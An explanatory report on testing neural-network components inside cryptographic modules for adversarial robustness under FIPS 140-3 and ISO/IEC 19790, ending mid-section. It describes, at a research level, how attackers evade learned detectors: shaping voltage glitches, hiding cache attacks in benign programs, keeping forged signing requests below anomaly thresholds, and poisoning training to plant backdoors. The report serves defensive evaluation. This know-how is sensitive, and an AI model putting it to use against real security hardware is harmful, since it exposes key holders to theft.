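# Testing AI components in cryptographic modules for adversarial robustness

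## What is a cryptographic module, and when is it AI-enabled?

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption, digital signatures and related operations, and holds the keys they depend on. The chip in a bank card is one example. Governments require many modules to pass laboratory tests. Validation is the official confirmation, based on these tests, that a module meets the relevant standard. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standard FIPS 140-3 applies to modules that federal departments operate or that contractors operate for them.

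Such tests suit parts whose behaviour the designers specified in advance. The behaviour of a trained model, such as a small neural network, comes from data, and someone who studies the model may find inputs that it gets wrong every time. If a vendor put such a model inside a cryptographic module to help protect the keys, a laboratory would need a way to find out how easily an attacker could fool it.

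### The module and its boundary

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them to do cryptography internally. Other computers send it data and get results back, but they never receive a readable key. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* describes the Luna T7, which holds certificate number 5450. A smart card does a similar job on one chip, and NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009) gives it as an example of a single-chip module. Software can also be a cryptographic module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the website of the US and Canadian validation scheme, lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a library that supplies encryption to Go programs. The library has no physical casing, so its certificate marks physical security as not applicable.

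Each of these modules is defined by a boundary. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international requirements standard numbered ISO/IEC 19790, defines the cryptographic boundary as an "explicitly defined perimeter" around all of a module's components. This boundary determines which parts the laboratory tests. The module can be much smaller than the product a customer buys. According to ExecutiveBiz, Thales builds the Luna T7 into a plug-in card, a network appliance, a cloud service and a key-management product. The certificate covers only the module. Similarly, the Go library's certificate gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module.

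The module's boundary encloses its sensitive security parameters, which are keys and other values whose disclosure or alteration would compromise the module. NIST's 2009 draft divides these into critical parameters, such as private keys and passwords, which must stay secret, and public parameters, such as a public key, which anyone may read but nobody may replace. Zeroisation is the erasure of keys and other secrets, for instance when the module detects tampering. It keeps the secrets from a thief, but a false alarm erases them for the rightful owner too.

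### The four security levels

The levels go back to FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the US standard, published in 1994. According to the Federal Register (2019), a government and industry working group wanted one standard to cover everything from low-value administrative data to data that protects lives, in locations ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. The cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels of ISO/IEC 19790, but higher levels require more protection around them.

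NIST has retired its 2009 draft, and nobody should take the detailed rules in it as current, but its description of the steps is still the plainest:

- Level 1 asks for no physical protection beyond production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals that an intruder has to break.
- At Level 3 the module should have a high probability of detecting an intrusion and responding to it, for example by erasing its unencrypted secrets when someone opens a cover.
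- Level 4 puts a complete protective envelope around the module, so that it can work where nobody is guarding it.

A module receives an overall rating and a level in each of 11 areas, including physical security, self-tests and the management of sensitive security parameters. None of the 11 areas is specifically about trained models. ISO/IEC 19790 also warns in its introduction that conformity "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure". This warning applies whether or not a module uses AI.

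### How the standards fit together

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements for modules from ISO/IEC 19790 and its requirements for testing them from ISO/IEC 24759, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. The current edition of ISO/IEC 24759, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), specifies the laboratories' test methods and the evidence vendors must supply. Accredited independent laboratories test the modules, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reviews the results and issues certificates. NIST counts more than 5,000 modules validated since the programme began. Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to historical status on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026).

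ISO and IEC issued new versions of both standards in February 2025, but NIST's page, last updated in November 2025, still cites the 2012 edition of the requirements and the 2017 edition of the tests. As validation authority, the programme may modify, add or delete tests and demands for vendor evidence, which it does through the SP 800-140 series of documents. In principle, it could therefore add a test for trained models before the next ISO revision, though the test would presumably have to be based on an existing requirement.

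The Common Criteria are a separate international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, including smart cards. The vendor or a group of buyers writes down the threats and the security claims, and an evaluation laboratory checks the product against them. Evaluators also try to break into the product, and they score each attack by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. This score is called the attack potential. A smart card chip may well have both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS certificate.

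### A trained model in the module: an invented example

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from written rules. The following imaginary device illustrates the difference.

The example is a Level 3 hardware security module, and the threat is fault injection. An attacker with physical access to the module briefly disturbs its power supply to try to make the processor skip an instruction or get a calculation wrong. With some implementations of the RSA signature algorithm, a single faulty signature is enough to work out the private key. To detect these attacks, the module reads an on-chip voltage sensor 1,000 times a second. A glitch may last less than a millionth of a second, and instantaneous readings a millisecond apart would miss nearly every attack, so the sensor holds the lowest and highest voltage since the previous reading. After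 each reading, a small neural network takes the latest 32 pairs of values, 64 numbers in all, and computes a score between 0 and 1. If any one score exceeds a threshold, the module zeroises.

A conventional design would use a written rule to erase the keys if the voltage falls below 1.08 volts or rises above 1.32. A tester who reads that rule knows to try voltages just inside and just outside each limit. But the chip's own activity makes the supply dip, so the limits have to be fairly loose, and a careful attacker may find a glitch that stays between them. The network could do better because it can use the pattern across 32 milliseconds as well as the depth of any one dip.

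To build the network, the vendor's engineers record windows of readings from sample modules, some during normal work and some while they deliberately glitch the supply. They label each window, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until the scores agree with the labels nearly all the time. The finished parameters go into the firmware, and only a firmware update can change them. Written out, with $x$ for the 64 numbers, the network is

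$$h = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad s = \sigma(v \cdot h + c), \qquad \text{zeroise if } s > t$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $t$ is the threshold. If $h$ has 16 entries, then $W$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ together contain 1,057 parameters.

The computation involves no randomness, so a laboratory that has the parameters can recompute any score exactly. But it can't tell from the parameters which windows will set off the alarm. The specification gives only the goal, "detect fault-injection attempts", and no single parameter corresponds to a kind of glitch. The laboratory can't try every input either, since 64 eight-bit numbers have $2^{512}$ combinations. For a network this small, mathematical proof can settle some questions, such as whether any window within stated limits scores below the threshold. But someone has to state those limits first,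 and the engineers need the network largely because they can't describe exactly what every fault attempt looks like.

It isn't obvious how the network's 1,057 parameters would be classified under the present standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The standard treats a bitstream, the data that configure a reprogrammable chip at start-up, as "a highly customized form of executable code", and network parameters could plausibly be treated the same way. They also look like sensitive security parameters, because anyone who altered them could switch off the alarm. The classification would affect which protections apply.

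### Which combinations of AI and cryptography count

A cryptographic module is AI-enabled if a learned component inside its boundary affects a security function. The imaginary device qualifies because its network decides when to erase the keys. A model in the same casing that only predicted when the cooling fan would wear out would not make the device AI-enabled.

People also speak of AI and cryptographic modules together in three other situations, where the problems are different:

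- AI software outside the boundary may call on the module. Yubico (2026) advertises its YubiHSM 2 FIPS as protection for, among other things, "non-human identities", which means the credentials of machines and programs. An AI agent that asks a module to sign payments would have such a credential. If someone tricks the agent, the module will correctly sign a payment that nobody should have made, and testing the module harder would not reveal the problem.
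- AI can serve as a tool for attacking or testing modules. A neural network trained on recordings of a chip's power consumption can help recover its keys, for instance. The chip itself may contain no AI whatever.
- A module can protect an AI model, by holding the key that decrypts the model's parameters or by signing the model file so that users notice any alteration. The model is then just data, and the module would handle a payroll file in the same way.

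A validation laboratory has to test a trained model only if the model is inside the module's boundary. The same voltage network would fall outside the boundary if it ran on a monitoring server next to the module. A vendor might draw the boundary to avoid this testing, but that seems hard to defend for a tamper alarm, because a module that relies on an outside part to trigger key erasure has no complete tamper response of its own.

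### Adversarial robustness and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a learned component keeps giving correct outputs when someone is trying to make it give wrong ones. Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on ordinary data, usually data that the engineers collected in the same way as the training data and set aside for testing.

Suppose the voltage network flags 9,990 of 10,000 recorded fault attempts that were not used in its training. Its miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to flag, is 0.1% for the kinds of glitches the engineers thought to make. An attacker searches for one glitch that gets through and then repeats it, perhaps on every module of the same type, rather than picking glitches at random from the engineers' collection. The miss rate against him may therefore be close to 100%, even though the laboratory's figure is correct for the recorded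 attempts.

In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the network's decision on a window $x$, let $y$ be the correct decision, and let $A(x)$ be the set of windows that an attacker could produce in place of $x$, including $x$ itself. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Pr[f(x') = y \text{ for every } x' \in A(x)]$$

Robust accuracy can never be the higher of the two, and a single bad window in $A(x)$ is enough to count against the network.

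Most of the difficulty is in choosing $A(x)$. In image recognition, researchers often let it contain every picture that differs from the original by a tiny amount at each pixel, but a limit like that makes little sense for a power supply. The attacker can change the voltage as much as his equipment allows, and nobody checks whether the waveform looks natural. However, the glitch still has to disrupt the processor in a way that is useful to him, because he gains nothing from a harmless ripple that the network misses. A tester who has the network but not the chip can't tell which of the missed windows are real attacks.

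False alarms also matter. The network makes 1,000 decisions a second, so if it wrongly flagged one in a million normal events, it would erase the keys about every 17 minutes. Limiting false erasures to one every ten years would require a false alarm rate of roughly one in 300 billion. This is a question of ordinary accuracy, but it becomes one of robustness when someone with access to the power line deliberately triggers the alarm to destroy the keys and halt the owner's business for the day. Whether this would count as a compromise under ISO/IEC 19790 is debatable. The definition includes loss of the module's availability but seems to tie it to a bypass of security functions, which doesn't happen when the module erases its own keys.

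In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give the wrong output. In a poisoning attack, which can start before the module exists, the attacker alters the training data or the training process to change what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a particular trigger.

The aims of ISO/IEC 24759 include a high degree of objectivity and consistent results across laboratories. Accuracy suits these aims because two laboratories that test the same network on the same windows will get the same number. Robust accuracy suits them less well because it depends on every window in $A(x)$. Without a proof, a laboratory can only try some of these windows, and the number of failures it finds will depend on its staff's skill at attacking the network.

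## What do learned components do in security hardware, and how do they fare under attack?

Researchers have built real detectors much like the invented voltage network, and some report accuracy above 99%, but there are few deployed examples. No public validation certificate appears to name a learned component inside a module, and no talk title in the International Cryptographic Module Conference's *Conference Agenda 2026* (2026) is about one. The titles that mention AI are about topics such as using public AI services during a validation or tracing a model's origin. Titles are weak evidence, but vendors, laboratories and officials all speak at this conference, so the subject would probably have come up if vendors were submitting many such modules.

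### Detecting faults and tampering

A chip can sense a disturbance with ordinary logic gates. In a time-to-digital converter, a signal travels down a line of gates, and the circuit counts how many it passes in a fixed time. When the supply voltage dips, the gates slow down and the count falls. Temperature and age also change the count, so the sensor needs a rule for which changes to treat as suspicious. Guilley, Newell and Porteboeuf treat such a sensor as a binary classifier, with a curve relating the attacks it catches to its false alarms. Even a sensor with a simple threshold misses some attacks and raises some false alarms, and machine learning is meant to improve the tradeoff between the two.

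Researchers have used learned components for several tasks in security hardware. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, by Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues, reports that Facon and colleagues (2019) used machine learning to adjust each sensor's threshold individually, and that Shrivastwa and colleagues (2021) used it to classify digital sensor readings in real time. *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors*, a thesis from Delft, describes models that learn the instruction sequences of a security-sensitive program and flag departures from them. A patent document, *QUANTITATIVE DIGITAL SENSOR*, claims a classifier that sorts a sensor's alarms into true and false ones. Such a classifier would need especially careful testing, because an attacker who makes a glitch look like a false alarm gets past the system even though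 the sensor detected the glitch.

The detector that Gambra and colleagues built resembles the invented voltage network, except that it reads the chip's clock signal. Their target was an STM32F410RB, an ordinary microcontroller running at 16 MHz. Its program set all 32 bits of a register to one and reported the result. The researchers removed the external capacitors from the supply pins, which made the chip easier to disturb, and then lowered its core voltage for up to 88 nanoseconds at a time, varying the depth, length and timing of the dip. In 10,488 trials, the program finished normally 92.63% of the time and the chip reset 6.00% of the time. In another 1.35%, about 140 trials, the program gave a wrong result of the kind an attacker wants.

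An oscilloscope recorded the clock signal in each trial. The researchers reduced every recording to 500 samples and trained a six-layer network to sort the recordings into "no glitch", "glitch" and "glitch that resets the chip". Over ten training runs, the network classified 99.20% correctly on average and raised no false alarms. Most of its errors were resets that it took for ordinary glitches, which would still have set off an alarm. Based on the published scores, the miss rate was therefore about 0.07%.

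The rates come from a narrow set of recordings, though. To balance the three classes, the researchers kept only non-resetting glitches with a power between 20 and 27 picowatts and resetting glitches of at least 50 picowatts. If they kept all the clean recordings, roughly 2,000 of the 10,488 remained. Glitches below the 20 to 27 picowatt band are mostly useless to an attacker, since no fault occurred below 19.6 picowatts, but harmless dips in a real power supply may look a lot like them. The experiment can't show whether the network would raise an alarm at those dips. The reported rates also don't cover some real attacks above the band, where successful faults occurred at up to 96.8 picowatts. I would guess that those attacks are easier to detect.

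The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the data contained only about 450 clean recordings. If a detector raises no alarm in $n$ clean recordings, the highest false alarm rate $p$ still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 3/n$$

For 450 recordings this gives about 0.7%, and more if some of them were used for training. The invented module needed a rate of one in 300 billion. The experiment also did not include an attacker who knew about the detector. The glitches came from a grid of settings fixed in advance, and the network analysed oscilloscope recordings rather than running on the chip. Gambra and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and suggest real-time detection as an improvement.

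*HEED* (Nabhan, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because it uses a written rule instead of a learned model to detect attacks. The researchers placed three delay-line sensors near an encryption circuit on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, and attacked it with electromagnetic pulses from a small coil, which they moved across the chip in steps of 0.1 mm. The rule raises an alarm if a sensor's count changes by more than two from one clock cycle to the next. Slow warming doesn't trigger it, even though the count falls from about 104 at 20°C to about 95 at 125°C. A single sensor caught every fault the researchers injected into the circuit. In 1,650 tests with electrical noise and no attack, the system raised 17 false alarms (1%).

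Each of those tests covered only 21 clock cycles, less than half a microsecond, so a 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for an alarm that erases keys. The two studies used different attacks on different chips, so their percentages don't show which method is better. Still, a laboratory could reasonably ask a vendor to show that a neural network beats a one-line rule. Results from real chips also deserve more weight than simulated ones. *Delfines* (Ebrahimabadi, Mehjabin and colleagues, 2023), for example, found in simulation that digital sensors were highly effective against laser attacks.

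Any rule, learned or written, depends on sensors that change as the chip ages. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*, imitated ageing by running an FPGA for 535 hours at 85°C and 20% above its normal voltage. The count from a delay-line sensor fell 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4, mostly in the first 100 hours. The reading from a sensor that measures an oscillator's frequency changed by only 2.6%. The reading from the chip's built-in temperature sensor rose by six degrees, either because the sensor drifted or because the chip ran hotter. The sensor then began to return an invalid code equivalent to −273.15°C, and the researchers saw no alarm.

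None of these sensors is learned, but a network trained on their readings from fresh chips could soon receive inputs outside the range of its training data. HEED's rule should suffer less from slow drift because it compares neighbouring clock cycles. Guilley and Karimi propose adding a second sensor that runs rarely, so that it ages less and can serve as a reference for correcting the first. They tried machine learning for the correction, but also found a simple offset effective.

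Cetin and colleagues also discuss attacks designed to defeat the sensors. In one, called Chypnosis, the attacker lowers the supply voltage so quickly that the clock stops before the chip can erase its secrets, which remain in memory. In another, Chypothermia, the attacker cools the chip with liquid nitrogen. On one of the chips, the temperature and voltage readings stopped updating while the cooling continued. A neural network may be more vulnerable to a stopped clock than a simple comparison, because it usually needs more clock cycles to reach a decision. The laboratory would have to measure the full time from the disturbance to the key's erasure, because a correct score doesn't protect the key if it comes too late.

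At least one company, the French security-circuit supplier Secure-IC, has advertised a learned detector as a product. Guilley (2018), who was its chief technology officer, presented the detector, "Smart Monitor", in *Accurate fault detection & classification based on embedded machine learning algorithms*, so "accurate" is a vendor's claim. Secure-IC's web page for a related sensor, *Digital Sensor IP*, describes it as "ready for security certification", which is also a vendor's claim and doesn't mean the sensor is certified.

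### Detecting cache attacks

A software module often shares a processor with programs that its owner doesn't control, as in a cloud data centre. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker's program removes a piece of shared memory from the cache, waits, and then times a read of it. A fast read means that the encryption software used that memory in the meantime, and enough of these observations can reveal a key. Spectre, a related attack, makes the processor run instructions that it later cancels, and recovers secrets from the traces they leave in the cache.

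Processors' performance counters record events such as cache misses, and many cache attacks cause unusual numbers of these events. A model can use the counts for each running program to classify it as an attack or not. The operating system can then stop a flagged program, or switch on protections that would be too slow to use all the time. *Sherlock Holmes of Cache Side-Channel Attacks in Intel's x86 Architecture* (Mushtaq, Akram and colleagues, 2019) combines several learned models to detect attacks from these counts. Such a detector normally runs outside the cryptographic module, and it would make the module AI-enabled only if the vendor drew the module's boundary to include it.

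Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, reviewed 48 research papers on detectors of this kind. Only 22 acknowledged that an attacker might try to avoid detection, and only eight tested any modified attack. Kosasih asked the researchers for their code but ended up with only two working detectors, and built a similar third one, CacheGuardian-Sentinel. It is a neural network that reads five cache-related counts for every running program ten times a second.

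All three detectors ran on a computer with an Intel Core i7-9750H processor, against 1,000 harmless runs and 1,000 attacks. CacheGuardian-Sentinel made no mistakes. Payer's detector, which uses a written threshold, missed 13.9% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The neural network of Depoix and Altmeyer missed 15.7% of the attacks and flagged exactly half of the harmless runs, which included a stress test, a compiler, a decryption program and a compiler benchmark. The exact half suggests that the network got certain programs wrong every time, and in a later test it flagged the compiler benchmark in all 1,000 runs. The accuracy of such a detector therefore depends heavily on what else is running.

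Detection also depends on the settings. CacheGuardian-Sentinel missed 43% of the attacks when it took readings every 10 milliseconds instead of every 100. Kosasih reports that Mushtaq and colleagues argued in later work that learned models handle system noise better than thresholds do. That may be true of some models, but in Kosasih's comparison the written threshold had no false alarms and one of the two neural networks had hundreds.

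Kosasih then hid the attacks inside the compiler benchmark, in the function it calls most often, and ran them on only a small random fraction of the calls. This attacker knew that a detector might be reading the counters but didn't need any network's parameters. The table gives the results.

| Detector | Decides by | Miss rate, ordinary Spectre | Miss rate, ordinary Flush+Reload | Miss rate, either attack hidden | False alarm rate on the unmodified benchmark |
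|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Written threshold | 27% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | Neural network | 0% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | Neural network | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Depoix and Altmeyer's detector caught the hidden attacks only because it flagged the benchmark with or without an attack in it. The disguise slowed the attacker, but not always by much. Collecting enough data on a private key took just under six minutes when the attack code ran on one call in ten thousand, and about 18 hours when it ran on one call in ten million. CacheGuardian-Sentinel missed the attack in both cases, and Kosasih recovered 436 of the key's 459 bits.

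Retraining might seem the obvious repair. After Kosasih trained CacheGuardian-Sentinel on hidden attacks as well, it flagged all 1,000 attacks and also all 1,000 harmless runs. The trouble was in the counter readings. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that the readings from a harmless run fall in some set $S$, and $Q(S)$ the same probability for an attack. Every detector flags some set of readings, so

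$$1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \max_S \,|Q(S) - P(S)|$$

If performance counter readings have nearly the same distribution during attacks and harmless runs, a detector that catches 99% of the attacks must also flag nearly 99% of the harmless runs. In *SoK*, the published conference version of this research, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant difference in the counter values and concluded that detection with performance counters isn't ready for real-world deployment. A better network couldn't overcome this limit without better data. Kosasih's 2023 tests gave the detectors ten seconds per run. A detector that combined readings over several hours might find a difference too small to notice in ten seconds, but the attacker could have the key by then.

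An attacker can also choose an attack that is harder to detect. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) describes one that causes almost no cache misses, which makes detection with these counters infeasible. Kosasih also recounts experiments by Jiang, Soriente and Karame (2022) on Intel's protected enclaves, in which the attacker extracted as little as one bit each time the victim program ran. Existing tools couldn't detect this without raising many false alarms.

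### Matching fingerprints

Some security keys sold to the public, such as Yubico's YubiKey Bio, have a built-in fingerprint reader. The matcher compares an image from a small sensor with a stored template and determines whether the device may use its key. This matcher may or may not be a learned component. A classical matcher follows written rules to find the points where ridges end or fork and count how many line up with the template. Another design might use a neural network to compare the prints, or to tell a living finger from a rubber copy. A laboratory would need the design documents to know which kind it had.

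Biometric certification limits how often a stranger's finger may match, but an attacker seeking a false match can use an artificial print instead. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to generate fingerprint images that each matched many different people. They tested the images in software and didn't press fake fingers onto a card, so their work is evidence of a weakness in matching partial prints rather than of a practical attack on any particular product.

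### Spotting abnormal key use

A module will carry out a valid command from someone who has stolen the password. A model could check for signs of this in the record of requests, which shows who asked for which operation, with which key, when and how often. It would then allow the request, hold it for a person to approve or raise an alert. Commercial monitoring of this kind normally works on logs outside the module, so it doesn't make the module AI-enabled. For example, Microsoft advertises Defender for Key Vault as a way to detect unusual access to keys in its cloud.

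The hidden cache attacks suggest how a thief might evade such a model. Suppose a payment company's module signs about 10,000 transactions an hour, and the number normally varies by a few hundred. Twenty forged requests an hour would not stand out, and they would give the thief 480 signatures a day. A model inside the module might have little information besides the number of requests, because modules often receive only a short digest of the document to sign, which doesn't reveal the amount or the payee. If the model kept learning from new requests, the thief could also increase the number gradually until the model treated it as normal.

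Normal use also differs from customer to customer. A laboratory could measure how many forged requests the model lets through on test data, but the result might not hold for a customer with a different pattern of use.

### Generating and assessing randomness

Keys have to be unpredictable, and a neural network can't make them so by itself. A network with fixed parameters computes an output $G(z)$ from a starting value $z$, and

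$$H(G(z)) \le H(z)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A network could turn a 20-bit starting value into thousands of random-looking numbers, but an attacker with a copy of the network would need to try only about a million starting values. Engineers can train a network until its output passes statistical tests, but so does the output of a good cipher that encrypts 0, 1, 2 and so on under a key that everyone knows. A learned generator would need a physical source of randomness, just as a conventional one does. It would then replace a published algorithm that cryptographers have studied with one that they haven't.

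A learned model is more useful for assessing randomness. It reads a long run of bits from a source and predicts the next one. If it is right with probability $p$, an attacker with the same model can do at least as well, so the source supplies at most $-\log_2 p$ bits of unpredictability per bit of output. At $p = 0.6$ this is about 0.74 bits. A model's failure to beat chance proves much less, since a better model or someone who knows the circuit might still predict the bits.

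If a vendor put this predictor inside the module to shut down a failing noise source, an attacker who managed to replace the physical noise with the output of a cipher whose key he knew could predict the bits, and they would still look random to the model. No monitor that reads only the bits could reliably detect the change.

### Learned ciphers

Researchers have also tried to replace the cryptography itself with neural networks. In 2002 Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter proposed that two parties could agree on a key by synchronising two small neural networks. Each party starts with secret random parameters. Both networks receive the same public inputs, the parties tell each other the one-bit outputs, and each adjusts its parameters when the outputs match. After enough rounds the parameters are identical and can serve as a key.

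The scheme's designers hoped that an eavesdropper's network would synchronise much more slowly than the real parties' networks. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir broke the scheme in three ways that same year. In one attack, the eavesdropper trains her own network on the same public inputs. When its output differs from the one she overhears, she flips the output of the internal unit that was closest to giving the opposite answer, then updates her network as the real parties do.

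Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained networks to encrypt without giving them an algorithm. One network encrypted a message with a shared key, a second decrypted it with the same key, and a third tried to read it without the key. Training rewarded the first two when the second recovered the message and the third failed. The first two learned to communicate fairly reliably while the third did badly. This is evidence of security only against opponents like the third network. Coutinho and colleagues (2018) found that this kind of training tends to produce an insecure cipher unless the opponent is stronger. With a stronger opponent and a simpler network, the system learned the one-time pad, a cipher already known for about a century.

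A learned cipher would also fail algorithm validation, which comes before module validation in the US scheme. The laboratory runs an implementation on test inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, computed from the published standard. A learned cipher has no fixed specification, so the laboratory would have no correct outputs to compare against other than the network's own. If a vendor retrained the network from a different random start, the same message and key would probably give a different result, and products using the two versions could not decrypt each other's messages. Occasional decryption errors, which may be tolerable in an experiment, would also fail the test.

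A vendor could freeze the parameters and publish them as the specification. The laboratory could then check bit for bit that a product computes the published function, but the function would still need approval as an algorithm. Cryptographers would have to analyse it like any other new cipher, with no design reasoning to start from.

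## What does module validation test today, and what does it miss?

A learned cipher would fail validation at the algorithm tests. The hypothetical voltage network, however, could plausibly pass every step under current US and Canadian rules without anyone at the laboratory trying to fool it, because most of the steps check things other than the network's decisions.

### From laboratory to certificate

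The two governments announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in July 1995. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office had until then assessed encryption products for itself, without standard requirements. Now the vendor hires an accredited laboratory to check its module against a fixed list of requirements. The manual calls this conformance testing, and Lawlor (2025), in a talk for a testing laboratory, describes the process as "highly prescriptive".

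The algorithm tests compare an implementation's outputs with known correct answers. They lead to a certificate separate from the module's. NIST's module certificate for the Go library lists each mode of AES, the standard cipher, next to its algorithm certificate number, A8028.

The finished module repeats a small version of this check on itself, called a known-answer self-test. It encrypts a stored message with a stored key and compares the result with a stored answer. According to atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, a module under FIPS 140-3 has to test each algorithm before its first use, whereas the older standard required the tests at power-up. The algorithm that checks the firmware needs its own self-test, since a faulty one might accept any firmware.

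The technique for checking firmware depends on the security level. Level 1 allows any approved technique, Level 2 requires a digital signature or a keyed authentication code, and Levels 3 and 4 require a digital signature (atsec, 2019). At Level 3, therefore, the vendor signs the firmware at the factory, and the module verifies the signature before running the code.

The laboratory tests physical security on samples of the device. At Level 2, a tester tries to get inside without leaving marks, and at Level 3 the tester also opens covers and doors to see whether the module erases its secrets. From Level 3 up, the laboratory also checks how the module behaves when the temperature or voltage leaves its normal range. Leakage of secrets through power consumption or timing falls under a separate area, non-invasive security.

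The laboratory also checks the security policy, a document that the vendor writes and NIST publishes with the certificate. It describes the module's services, who may use them and how to operate the module securely. It is the only detailed account of the module that most buyers see.

The government reviews a module after a laboratory has tested it. During testing, the programme has no detailed information about the module, according to NIST's *IUT list*, the public list of implementations under test. When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to a list of modules in process. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks one Intel module through that list from June 2025 to May 2026. The module waited 250 days for a reviewer, spent 50 days in two review stages, and spent another 40 days waiting for the laboratory to resolve comments. Reviewers work from the laboratory's report, so they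 are unlikely to discover a weakness the laboratory did not test for.

### How a test requirement works

ISO/IEC 24759 divides each requirement into parts, which NIST's manual explains. An assertion is a statement copied directly from ISO/IEC 19790 that must be true of the module. Vendor evidence is the documentation or other information the vendor must supply. Test evidence consists of instructions to the tester.

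Assertion AS02.24 is a typical example. Some modules offer both approved and unapproved algorithms, and a program that calls the module needs to know which kind it is getting. The requirement works like this:

- The assertion is that every service gives an indication when it uses an approved algorithm in an approved manner.
- As vendor evidence, the vendor supplies documentation that specifies the indicator for each service.
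- Under test evidence TE02.24.01, the tester checks this documentation. Under TE02.24.02, the tester runs all the services and checks that the indicator is unambiguous.

Even the simple requirement for an indicator needed interpretation. The programme publishes numbered rulings called Implementation Guidance, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists the changes to them. NIST issued the indicator guidance, 2.4.C, in May 2021 and revised it twice in 2023, once to follow the wording of the two test instructions more closely.

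The test works well because the module has a finite list of services and the tester can run every one, so two laboratories should get the same answer. If an assertion instead required a module to detect fault-injection attempts, the tester would have no complete list of attempts to run.

NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, sorts test evidence by whether the tester has to read the vendor's documents or source code, run the module, or test it physically. For documents other than the security policy and source code, the programme needs only an assurance that the laboratory checked them. If the main evidence for the voltage network were the vendor's own accuracy report, government reviewers might therefore never see it.

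### The voltage network in the algorithm tests and self-tests

The algorithm tests would not cover the voltage network, since it isn't an approved cryptographic algorithm. The laboratory would test the module's RSA and AES just as it would without the network.

A self-test is more likely. ISO/IEC 19790 requires a module to test not only its approved algorithms but also its critical functions, which are the other security functions that its secure operation depends on. A laboratory could reasonably classify the network as a critical function. The vendor might then store 20 windows of sensor readings with the correct scores and have the module recompute the scores at start-up.

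This test would catch a failing memory cell or a mistake in the multiplication code. It would say very little about missed attacks. Suppose a fault in a function affects a fraction $q$ of its inputs, and the tester tries $n$ inputs at random. The chance that every test passes anyway is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A typical coding error in AES corrupts a large share of the outputs. If it corrupts half of them, 20 tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. But an attacker trying to get a glitch past the network needs only a few suitable windows. If one window in a million is suitable, even 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing them all.

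Conventional cryptography can have this problem too. In 2015, OpenSSL's developers fixed a squaring routine in the widely used encryption library that gave wrong results for so few inputs that random tests would almost never find them. Because squaring has a definition, engineers can use formal methods to prove that a routine is correct for every input. Two talks at the International Cryptographic Module Conference in April 2026 mentioned formal methods for cryptographic code in their titles. The network has no comparable definition, so engineers can't prove it correct in the same way.

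The correct output of AES comes from a published standard that the vendor didn't write. The network has no such specification, so the vendor would get the 20 stored scores by running the network, and the self-test would compare the network with itself. If the network gave a dangerous glitch a score of 0.1, the self-test would treat 0.1 as the correct answer.

### The integrity check

The network's parameters are part of the firmware, so the signature covers them. If $m$ is the firmware, $H$ a hash function and $\tau$ the vendor's signature, the module runs the firmware only if

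$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\, H(m),\, \tau) = \text{true}$$

This is a strong test of whether $m$ has changed since the vendor signed it, because an attacker who altered even one of the 1,057 parameters would need a new signature. But it does not test how good the parameters were when the vendor signed them.

For example, suppose a build error set every parameter to zero before the vendor signed the firmware. All 16 entries of $h$ would be zero, and with the usual squeezing function every window would score 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the module would never raise an alarm. The integrity check would still pass, and so would a self-test whose stored answers came from the same broken build.

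Which rules apply could depend on where the parameters are stored. NIST's guidance on reprogrammable chips applies the integrity test only to bitstreams that remain stored in the chip, and requires a load test whenever a bitstream enters from outside. The same would presumably apply to network parameters if the programme treated them like bitstreams. A vendor could also store the parameters in memory that accepts data only once. In April 2026, NIST rewrote its definition of such memory and expanded the evidence that vendors must supply. All of these rules are about whether someone could change the parameters.

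A functional test would catch the all-zero network. The tester could disturb the supply, see whether the module erases its keys, and check that it reports the erasure, which NIST covers in guidance 9.7.B. Passing would show that at least one disturbance sets off the alarm and that the alarm is connected to the erasure. But a network that caught large disturbances and missed carefully shaped ones would also pass.

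### Which requirement would cover the network?

How much more the laboratory would test depends on what the vendor claims for the network. No title in the guidance log mentions machine learning, and several existing categories could apply.

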